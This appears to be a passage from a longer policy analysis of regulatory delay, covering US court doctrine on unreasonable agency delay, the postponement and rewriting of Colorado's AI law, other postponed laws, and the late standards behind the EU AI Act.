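In October 1969, five environmental groups asked the US Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, to take DDT off the market. He could issue a notice of cancellation, but the manufacturer could then demand a review by scientists and a public hearing, which could easily take more than a year while the product stayed on sale. If he found an "imminent hazard to the public", he could also suspend sales at once, until the proceedings ended. The groups asked him to do both.

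Hardin issued notices for four uses of DDT, including those on tobacco and shade trees, and invited comments on the rest. He did not answer the request for a suspension. When the groups sued, the government argued that a court had no final order to review, because Hardin was still considering what to do.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1970). The judges accepted that a delay is not always a refusal, and that courts are badly placed to set the order of an agency's work. But they held that an agency cannot avoid review by staying silent when its silence has "precisely the same impact" on people's rights as a refusal.

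A request for suspension fits this description unusually well because a suspension only covers the period before the final decision. While Hardin did not answer, DDT stayed on sale, just as it would have if he had said no. Cancellation was different because a later decision could still give the groups most of what they wanted. The court reserved judgment on that request and told Hardin either to decide or to explain the delay.

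The judges left the decision on suspension to Hardin but told him to make it and give his reasons. A month later, he declined to suspend any use of DDT. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the D.C. Circuit concluded from his stated reasons that he had found a "substantial question" about DDT's safety, and that the law therefore required him to issue cancellation notices. Hardin had wanted to keep studying which uses were essential, but the court said this study belonged in the public procedure that the notices would start. It also sent the suspension question back to be decided again, because he had never explained what he would count as an imminent hazard.

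By then the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken over pesticide regulation. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, issued the notices but declined to suspend DDT. The court made him reconsider, and he declined again, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974). After the hearings, an examiner recommended withdrawing all the cancellations, but Ruckelshaus overruled the examiner and cancelled nearly all remaining uses on 14 June 1972. The ban took effect at the end of that year, with exceptions for public health, quarantine and a few minor crops (EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972)). The appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973.

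The groups therefore got an answer about suspension within months of suing, but they never won a suspension. Many uses of DDT stayed legal for more than three years after the groups petitioned, and Americans applied about 13 million pounds of it in 1971 alone, mostly to cotton. The 1970 ruling still mattered, because it forced Hardin to write the statement that the court used against him in 1971. The lawsuits' role in causing the ban is less certain, because Hardin had announced in 1969 that he intended to cancel all uses not essential to human health, and DDT use had been falling for a decade.

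### A pilot in a "holding pattern"

Courts still sometimes treat silence as a refusal. Eric Friedman, an airline pilot with diabetes, applied in April 2015 for the medical certificate he needed to return to his job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted 90 days of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which uses a sensor under the skin. Friedman refused, and his doctors and a panel of experts supported him. The FAA twice set a deadline and warned that it would reject his application if he did not agree by then. It let both deadlines pass and told him that his application "remains under consideration".

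In *Friedman v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had put Friedman in a "holding pattern". The court treated this as a refusal and told the FAA to give reasons, though it admitted the irony of demanding reasons for a refusal that the FAA did not think it had issued. More time would have changed nothing, because the FAA had made clear that it would not move until Friedman gave in, which he refused to do. The same argument is harder to make for an applicant whose file nobody has reached yet.

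### The six TRAC factors

For such applicants, the main law is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It requires federal agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and courts to compel action "unreasonably delayed". Congress did not define either phrase. In *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (*TRAC*), decided in 1984, the D.C. Circuit drew on its earlier cases to list six factors for judging delay. Most federal appeals courts now use these factors or similar ones.

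1. *A rule of reason.* The time an agency takes must be reasonable. The D.C. Circuit sets no fixed limit but generally expects a decision within weeks or months, and occasionally within a year or two.
2. *A timetable from Congress.* A deadline, or any other sign of the speed Congress expected, helps to show what is reasonable. In most courts a missed deadline does not settle the case. The Fourth and Tenth Circuits are stricter and hold that judges must order an agency to act once it has missed a firm date.
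3. *Health and welfare.* Judges should tolerate less delay when these are at stake than in purely economic regulation.
4. *Competing priorities.* Judges should consider what more important or equally important work would suffer if the agency hurried.
5. *Harm from the delay.* They should also consider what people lose by waiting, and how much.
6. *No need for bad faith.* A delay can be unreasonable even if nobody stalled on purpose.

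Under the last of the six factors, plaintiffs don't have to prove that an agency is stalling rather than just overloaded, which is difficult to do. But none of the factors directly concerns whether the agency is learning anything by waiting. Judges can consider how difficult the task is under the rule of reason, but they may also excuse a delay simply because the agency is busy.

Two Supreme Court rulings keep many challenges to agency delay out of court before a judge considers these factors. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. Biber's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes continuing confusion about how far this presumption extends.

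In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the government do more to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can challenge an agency's delay only if the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires, so a broad duty to manage land well was not enough.

If the labour authority from the earlier examples were an American agency, a job applicant who sued to make it punish one employer for using a biased hiring tool would probably lose under *Heckler*. Someone who sued because it was doing too little about AI in general would lose under *SUWA*. A challenger would have the strongest case if a statute required the authority to issue a rule on bias tests and it had issued none.

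Even a plaintiff who wins usually gets only a decision, which may be a refusal. According to Gavoor and Platt's *Agency Delay and the Courts* (2025), judges may set a date, ask the agency to propose a timetable or demand progress reports, much as the triclosan settlement did, but they may not dictate the outcome. Congress has made an exception for citizenship applicants, who can ask a court to decide if the immigration service has not done so within 120 days of their interview, though most courts send the case back to the agency.

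### A tribe in a queue and tours over national parks

In 1990 the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, which represents about 1,500 people on Cape Cod, petitioned the federal government to recognise them as an Indian tribe. Recognition would free the tribe from many state laws and open welfare programmes to its members, who had neither benefit while they waited. The council took four and a half years to answer a request for more information. In 1996 the Bureau of Indian Affairs put the petition on a list of those ready for consideration. Five years later it was third in line, and government auditors estimated that clearing the list could take 15 years.

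In *Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, Inc. v. Norton* (2003), the D.C. Circuit overturned a district court's order that the government decide the Mashpee's petition for tribal recognition within one year, because the lower court had given no weight to competing priorities. Both sides agreed that most of the delay came from a shortage of staff. Each petition needed a historian, an anthropologist and a genealogist, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs had, on average, fewer than 11 people for this work. Moving the Mashpee to the front would have pushed other groups back. But the appeals court did not rule that the delay was reasonable. It told the lower court to assess the case again, and noted that a judge could monitor the bureau's progress even without finding that it had broken the law.

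The other case began with a law that Congress passed in 2000 to control sightseeing flights over national parks. When a company applied to run such flights, the FAA and the National Park Service had to draw up a plan for the park and "make every effort" to decide within two years. Existing operators could keep flying in the meantime. The FAA cared most about air safety and the Park Service about the parks and their visitors, and they disagreed on issues such as how to measure background noise. After twelve years, they had not completed any plans.

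Congress then let the agencies replace a plan with a voluntary agreement, but every operator at the park had to sign. An operator that refused could go on flying almost without restrictions while its rivals accepted limits. The agencies could have threatened such operators with a stricter plan, but after twelve years without any plan, the threat was not credible. By 2020 only two parks had agreements.

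In the D.C. Circuit's *In re Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility* (2020), groups representing park employees and visitors asked for plans or agreements at seven parks. The judges called a 19-year delay too long and gave the agencies 120 days to propose a schedule for all 23 parks that still needed a plan or agreement. The judges expected the work to take two years and required a progress report every 90 days. The agencies could still choose which parks to address first and what each plan would contain.

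The agencies cited competing priorities, as the bureau had in the Mashpee case, and the court agreed that this factor seemed to favour them. But it blamed the delay mainly on their quarrel, which a court order could end more readily than it could have supplied the bureau with genealogists. Congress had also set a timetable in the parks case. Because the schedule covered every park, nobody had to lose a place in a queue.

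### Can a backlog excuse itself?

Critics of the *TRAC* factors think judges too often measure an agency's delay against its own usual pace. In the earlier example of the labour authority, the wait for a new complaint about a hiring tool grew to ten years. A judge who compared one applicant's wait with everyone else's would see nothing unusual in that, and the wait considered normal would lengthen as the backlog grew.

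Something similar happened to Baoming Chen, a Chinese citizen living in the United States. In April 2021 he applied for a waiver so that he could attend a visa interview in China without the risk of being unable to return. He sued after nearly two years without an answer. The district court accepted that human welfare was at stake but dismissed the case in 2024. It found that the immigration service generally handled applications in the order they arrived, which satisfied the rule of reason, and that a ruling for Chen would only move him ahead of others. In February 2026 his lawyers, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues, asked the Supreme Court to abandon the *TRAC* factors. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that courts using the factors measure delay against the agency's own practice, although Congress required a reasonable time. The petition is advocacy, but the ruling against Chen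 supports its description of the factors.

Defenders of judicial restraint answer that a judge sees only one of the many files before the agency. In a 1991 case about generic drugs, which the Mashpee ruling followed, the D.C. Circuit refused to move one company up the queue because this would produce "no net gain". It left the staff shortage to Congress and the president. Others defend the six factors because no simple rule would suit all of Congress's instructions to agencies, which range from firm deadlines to mere suggestions.

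The argument about queues is convincing when one applicant wants to overtake others who have waited as long. It is weaker when the whole queue is too slow, because a court can then order a schedule for everyone, as one did for the parks. Judges have also sometimes accepted that an order will take resources from other people. Gavoor and Platt cite a case about late disability hearings in Maine, where an appeals court worried about applicants in other states but still ordered faster hearings, reasoning that enforcing almost any right uses scarce resources.

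Gavoor and Platt counted 103 published appeals court rulings on such claims from 1992 to 2022 and found that the plaintiff usually lost. Their count leaves out settlements and cases that ended because the agency acted, so it probably understates what people gain by suing. The results are also hard to predict. They cite a report that found courts had condemned a delay as short as five months and accepted one as long as ten years.

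Under one proposal, courts would replace the *TRAC* factors with a closer look at how an agency works, why it is late and how much longer it expects to take. The proposal doesn't include an exact test, but it suggests that courts might also give more weight to an agency's choices about staff and resources. This approach would make it easier to tell a fair queue from a neglected one, though plaintiffs might still lose if the agency showed that it was short of staff.

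An agency can also end a lawsuit by doing what the plaintiff wants. Chen appealed on a Friday in August 2024, and the immigration service approved his waiver the following Monday. The timing suggests that no difficult question about his application remained by then, though it may have been a coincidence. The Second Circuit dismissed his appeal because he no longer needed an order, and his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to let such cases continue. They argue that otherwise the government can prevent a ruling on its delays by approving the application of anyone who appeals.

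## What happens to laws whose start dates are postponed?

Many laws start a year or more after they pass, so that companies and officials can prepare. Legislatures sometimes postpone the start date, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act. A court can order an agency to meet a deadline set by Congress, but it generally can't stop a legislature from changing its own deadline. Colorado postponed its AI law twice, and by the second postponement it had replaced most of the law before any of it applied to anyone.

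### How Colorado's law changed before it began

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered AI systems that companies use in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent them from discriminating. Companies that used them would also have had to assess and manage the risks, tell people about the system's role, and let them appeal decisions. The law was to start on 1 February 2026.

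Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law but published "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). He also asked the legislature to revisit the law before it took effect (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Companies therefore had reason from the beginning to expect changes.

A task force looked for a compromise for about a year, but the talks failed and the legislature adjourned in May 2025 without changing the law. Wilson (2025) reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* that two groups of legislators proposed competing rewrites after Polis put AI on the agenda of a special session that August. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, one of the 2024 law's architects, said on a Sunday night that negotiators had reached a deal. It would have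 simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed the liability of AI developers and the companies that use their systems. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, and Rodriguez cut his bill so that it only moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. The House passed it by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3.

Supporters of the delay said they needed time. Representative William Lindstedt, who led the rival bill, called the delay "extremely prudent" and wanted a whole session to get the law right. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short" and hoped for clearer rules. KUNC reports that five other leading Democrats had also pressed for a delay, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would enforce the law.

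Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, saying it had rejected a compromise that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses accepted. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill once all it did was change the date, and said that the big technology companies "did not want any liability". Some Democrats in both chambers voted against the delay.

The new date left little time for what the delay was meant to achieve. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) that the next regular session would end in May. If legislators agreed on changes then, the attorney general would have only weeks to write rules, and employers only weeks to adjust, unless the legislature moved the date again.

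Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. Governor Polis had earlier replaced the task force with his own working group, which in March published a framework without bias audits or detailed plans for reducing risks. On 9 April Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department soon joined the suit. They argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their products (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

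The delays add up to only eleven months, but the replacement lacks most of the duties meant to prevent discrimination.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that an automated system plays a part in the decision | Yes | Yes |
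| Explain an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Keep records for three years | Yes | Yes |

The 2024 law would have required employers to look for bias in a hiring tool before it harmed anyone. The 2026 law lets employers use the tool without assessing it, but they must tell a rejected applicant what part the tool played in the decision. The applicant can then correct mistakes in the data and ask a person to reconsider.

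Discrimination is still illegal under older laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) adds that using an automated system is no defence and voids contracts that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. The new law also covers some federally regulated companies that the old one partly exempted, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, but it exempts health care providers from most of its duties, except in decisions about jobs and financial assistance.

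Polis's office called the result a "nation-leading model". *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (Duball, 2026) reports that the head of the Colorado Technology Association, a member of the governor's working group, welcomed a "more balanced path". Rodriguez, who also sponsored the rewrite, said it was less comprehensive than before and added, "I am not happy with that." The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the industries most likely to use such systems.

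Support for the rewrite was nevertheless broad. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which records a Senate hearing on 5 May, lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the technology association as supporters. Consumer Reports, several labour groups and the state's chamber of commerce asked for amendments. The summary lists no opponents. Consumer groups may have thought the rewrite a fair compromise, or may have preferred a weaker law to one that seemed unlikely ever to take effect.

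### Why legislators could agree on a later date

In Florida, opponents of an AI bill only had to keep it from a vote. Opponents of Colorado's law had a harder task, because it would take effect on the set date unless a majority voted to change it. Most legislators may still vote for a delay even when few of them want one for its own sake.

Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 40 want a law to start as written, 40 want to weaken it first, and 20 want to wait for a compromise. Each of the two larger groups would rather wait than accept the other's plan.

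| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | Start | Delay | Weaken |
| 40 members | Weaken | Delay | Start |
| 20 members | Delay | Either | Either |

A delay beats starting the law by 60 votes to 40, and it beats weakening the law by the same margin. If nobody's preferences have changed by the next session, the delay wins again. This can happen even if no member is stalling. Most would rather settle the question their way than delay.

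The cycle ends when one of the alternatives becomes more or less attractive. xAI's lawsuit may have had this effect in Colorado. On 24 April 2026 Attorney General Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause enforcement, and a judge agreed three days later. Even if the old law had started on 30 June, he could not have enforced it at first, so its supporters had less to lose by accepting a weaker one. But in March, before xAI sued, the governor's working group had already proposed removing many of the same duties, so the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation.

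The delays also kept legislators from learning how the original law would work. If it had taken effect, companies would have produced impact assessments and reported discrimination to the attorney general. These requirements resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is scarce. In two years, the legislature mostly learned which changes the interested groups would accept. That helped it write a bill that could pass, but didn't show how often the tools discriminate or what it costs to check them.

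Business groups reasonably replied that if most legislators already expected to rewrite the law, a short delay could save companies from spending money on duties that would soon disappear. This argument is strongest for a single delay with a realistic timetable, but the first delay had no realistic timetable.

### In force, but not yet enforced

In November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new law to start on 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026). Duball notes that the legislature's next regular session begins after that date, too late to postpone the law's start again.

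The attorney general must adopt rules by the same day. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. A revised draft followed on 6 October. One of the main questions is when a system "materially influences" a decision, because the duties apply only if it does. The draft would presume material influence if a decision maker reviewed the system's output and the outcome matched it, though a company could rebut this with evidence.

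Businesses again asked for more time. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the duties to begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules appear, or at least for a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. On the same day, EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the attorney general to make the rules stronger.

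The objection about planning is fair, since companies will see the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. But the request would also continue a pattern in which each rewrite requires new preparation, and the time needed to prepare becomes a reason for another delay.

Even if the start date holds, enforcement may come later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* of 27 April (2026) also covers any replacement that the legislature enacted in that session. It gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that happens before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

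If the attorney general adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI could file its request as late as 12 January. If the court then took two months to rule, the order would protect violations up to 26 March. Under the order as written, the attorney general could never pursue an employer for failing to notify applicants in February. The order sets no deadline for the court's ruling. EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant, and if the case ended early, the protected period might be shorter.

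Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, because it gives individuals no right to sue. If a company can correct a violation, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to do so, except when the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

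### Other laws that started late or never

Four American laws from other fields show different ways a postponement can end. They were chosen because they are well known, so they don't show how common each ending is. Measuring that would require a list of all laws with a delayed start, including those that took effect on time without attracting attention.

| Law | Original date | Postponements | Outcome |
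|---|---|---|---|
| Formula cutting Medicare payments to doctors | 2003, for the first cut that Congress stopped | 17 laws from 2003 to 2014 | Congress repealed the formula in April 2015 |
| "Cadillac tax" on expensive employer health plans | 2018 | Two, first to 2020 and then to 2022 | Congress repealed the tax in December 2019 |
| REAL ID standards for identity cards | May 2008 | More than five, three of them between 2020 and 2022 | Airports began enforcing the standards in May 2025 |
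| Law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban | January 2025 | Five presidential orders in 2025 | A new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026 |

The Medicare and TikTok cases differ from Colorado's and from each other. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, had already cut fees by about 5% under its formula in 2002, so Congress was blocking further cuts, not the start of a new law. Congress left the TikTok law's start date unchanged, but the president told the Justice Department not to enforce it, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

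In two of the cases, postponement made the change harder to carry out. The Medicare formula set a target for spending on doctors' services and cut their fees when spending exceeded it. Congress repeatedly stopped the cuts but usually let the formula recover the excess through later cuts, so the scheduled cut grew from about 4% in 2003 to more than 20% by 2010. A 4% cut would have been unpopular, but a sudden 20% cut could have led many doctors to stop seeing Medicare patients.

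The Cadillac tax was a planned 40% tax on the part of a health plan's cost above a threshold. The law raised that threshold roughly in line with general prices, but health costs tended to rise faster. Each year of delay therefore increased the number of plans the tax would have affected when it started.

REAL ID became easier to enforce over time. Congress passed it in 2005, after the 11 September attacks, to make states check people's identity more carefully before issuing driving licences. About half the states passed laws or resolutions against it, many because of its cost or the risk to privacy. But states regularly replace licences, so they could gradually change their procedures and issue cards that met the standards. By 2020 all 50 states could issue them. When enforcement began in 2025, most travellers already had an acceptable document, and those who did not could still fly after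 extra identity checks.

The postponements gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, time to arrange a sale that left it with slightly less than 20% of the new American company. Some critics doubt that the deal meets the law's conditions, partly because the new company depends on ByteDance's recommendation algorithm. The law at least changed TikTok's ownership, but only a year after the deadline, and TikTok stayed available for nearly all of that year.

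### Who prepared and who organised

Opponents of the two laws that Congress repealed had strong reasons to keep campaigning. Doctors would have lost income under the Medicare formula. Large employers and unions disliked the Cadillac tax, which threatened health plans they had negotiated. The tax was expected to lower health spending and raise revenue, but few people would have noticed their own share of either benefit. In July 2019 the House voted 419 to 6 to repeal it.

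States were the main opponents of REAL ID, but they also did most of the work to prepare for it. Once a state had paid for new equipment and procedures, it gained little from another delay. Opposition to a postponed law can therefore weaken when the opponents have to prepare for it during the delay.

Companies prepare for a law only if they think it will start on schedule. Suppose a Colorado employer can build a risk management programme now for $100,000, or wait and build it in a hurry for $130,000 if the law starts. If *p* is the probability that the law starts as written, waiting costs $130,000 × *p* on average, so preparing now saves money only if *p* is above about 77%.

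Each postponement probably lowers that estimate. Fewer companies then prepare, so more can truthfully tell legislators they aren't ready, which strengthens the case for another delay. Greenberg Traurig told businesses in 2025 that the delay gave them time to plan, but that legislators might still refine or remove some requirements. Employers who ignored the most expensive duties of the 2024 law turned out to be right. Those who prepared early spent money on programmes the state no longer requires, although these may still help them avoid breaking older discrimination laws.

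Opponents of Colorado's law also had unusually powerful allies. The governor wanted changes from the day he signed it, the attorney general supported the first delay, and the federal government later joined a lawsuit against the law. Consumer groups and legislators defended the law, but nobody had yet received a benefit from it that they could lose. Job applicants who would have been better off under it could not have known that.

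Five cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and some may have a common cause, such as bad design. A badly designed law gives companies little reason to prepare, attracts many opponents and deserves to be rewritten. Many policy experts thought the Medicare formula was a poor way to control spending because it cut the fees of careful and wasteful doctors alike, so its repeal is not a clear example of opponents defeating a good rule by delay. In Colorado, many of the law's original supporters also agreed by 2025 that parts of it needed to change, but the legislature eventually removed much more than they had wanted to change.

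### Britain's missing AI bill

The United Kingdom has put off AI legislation at an earlier stage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this preference for waiting back about ten years. In 2016 a House of Commons committee wanted further study before regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought existing rules were sufficient. In its 2021 strategy, the government promised to consider the following year whether AI needed rules covering all sectors, but in 2022 it again preferred to rely on existing regulators.

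ChatGPT's release late that year raised new doubts about this approach. The government set up an institute to study the risks of advanced AI and hosted an international summit in 2023, but it did not regulate the development of the most powerful models. Labour won the 2024 election after promising to do so, but had not kept that promise when Ritchie and colleagues published their account in 2025. They recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI.

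A government can postpone a bill without a vote if it has never introduced the bill. In Colorado, legislators had to pass each delay openly and set a new date, so voters can find out who supported the delay and which duties disappeared. The British public had no text to compare with a later version, and no date that the government would have to extend.

Waiting at this earlier stage also has advantages. British companies have not spent money preparing for duties that were later dropped, and the government can still draft a bill that suits current AI systems. Meanwhile, existing regulators can act against many harmful uses of AI under laws they already enforce. Without a new law, protection is weakest in the development of the most advanced models, which those regulators do not directly oversee.

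## What happens when a body that works by consensus does not finish?

Colorado's legislators had to vote each time they postponed their AI law, but a body that works by consensus can postpone without a vote, because its work stays unfinished until the members agree. This has delayed AI rules in both the EU and the United Nations. European standards organisations missed the deadlines for technical standards that would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the EU then moved the start of some of the Act's main duties by a year or more. At the United Nations, states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not yet begun to negotiate a treaty.

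Standards organisations usually take consensus to mean that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point, and their national members normally vote before a standard is published. In the UN talks, consensus means that a single state can block any decision.

### How consensus favours the default

Suppose a committee of 40 experts is drafting a standard for testing AI hiring tools. Each expert sends 20 comments on the draft, and the committee settles 20 comments at each weekly meeting, so it needs 40 weeks to settle all 800. If another 40 experts join and comment as much, the committee needs 80 weeks. A member whose company would rather have no standard can send 100 extra comments and delay it by five weeks. The comments may all be sensible, which makes it awkward to complain about the delay.

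Where every member has a veto, the number of members matters even more. If each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real states bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds could be better or worse.

A veto also limits what the members can agree on. In the earlier example of three legislators, the existing law had a strictness of 2 and the chair's ideal was 3. If all three had to agree, the chair would accept nothing stricter than 4, because 4 is as far from the chair's ideal as the existing law is. A chair whose ideal was 2 would accept no change. The members who want a stricter law lose more from each month of waiting than the chair does, so they have more reason to make concessions.

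There are still good reasons to work by consensus. Companies don't have to follow a European standard, and states don't have to join a treaty, so a text that the most important users reject may change very little.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit, must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Commission explains that authorities then have to prove otherwise. A company may comply another way, but it must itself show that its methods are good enough.

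In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the organisations' joint committee, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, gives August 2025, which would have left only two months. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, so if the committee had finished on the last day allowed, companies would have had no time to apply the standards.

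The committee told EU governments that its progress was slow because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive anyone in the field has seen. The first request also came more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, so the experts spent that time writing standards for an unfinished law.

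These reasons suggest overload more than stalling, but outsiders can hardly check because draft standards are confidential while the work continues. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the process and that the public cannot see which organisations the experts represent. On 25 November 2026 the EU's Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). The inquiry examined openness and oversight, so it doesn't settle whether anyone slowed the work on purpose.

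The European Commission could not finish the standards itself. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it described standard-setting as private and "consensus-based". Its officials attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote, and the Commission cannot dictate technical content. It can refuse to cite a standard it finds inadequate. The AI Act also lets it issue its own "common specifications" when standards arrive late, so it had some power to end the delay.

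The Commission probably would not have been faster, because it was late with its own work too. It was due to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the second deadline it missed, and that officials said they needed time to work in feedback. A draft was out by mid-June (Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026)), about six weeks before the original start date.

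### A shortcut past the final vote

In autumn 2025 the boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards the Commission had requested. On 30 September they put new proposals on hold unless directly linked to that request. The hold lasts until the requested standards have been through a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes further measures the boards took in mid-October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the organisations would publish a standard without the usual formal vote. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

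Some experts objected. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, mentions their concerns without listing them and adds that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take them into account. Smith describes heated debates over working methods and participation, and sees a tension between working quickly and achieving technical quality and broad agreement.

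When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they avoid delaying the standard by leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. An expert might object that a method for measuring bias could be published despite a weakness they had pointed out, and that companies would rely on it in the meantime. The organisations replied that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the measures are exceptional and temporary.

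### From a condition to a fixed date

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of changes to the AI Act. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would start twelve months after that confirmation. Even if the support was still missing, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

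This design would have allowed the law to start earlier if the standards had come quickly. For stand-alone systems to be covered before the backstop date, the Commission would have had to confirm before 2 June 2027 that the standards were available. But the start date would also have depended on a committee in which the regulated companies take part. Until the backstop date, a company that wanted more time would have gained from every month of slow drafting.

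Parliament and the EU governments dropped the condition and made the backstop dates fixed. A slow committee no longer delays the law, and companies know when to be ready, although the duties can't start early even if the standards are ready early. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU on 29 June (European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). It entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), six days before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. Because those duties would have started by default, those who wanted a delay had to get the change into force before then.

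| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
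| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Much of the AI Act therefore went ahead. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules that already applied, along with new transparency duties (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers about their chatbots from August (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026).

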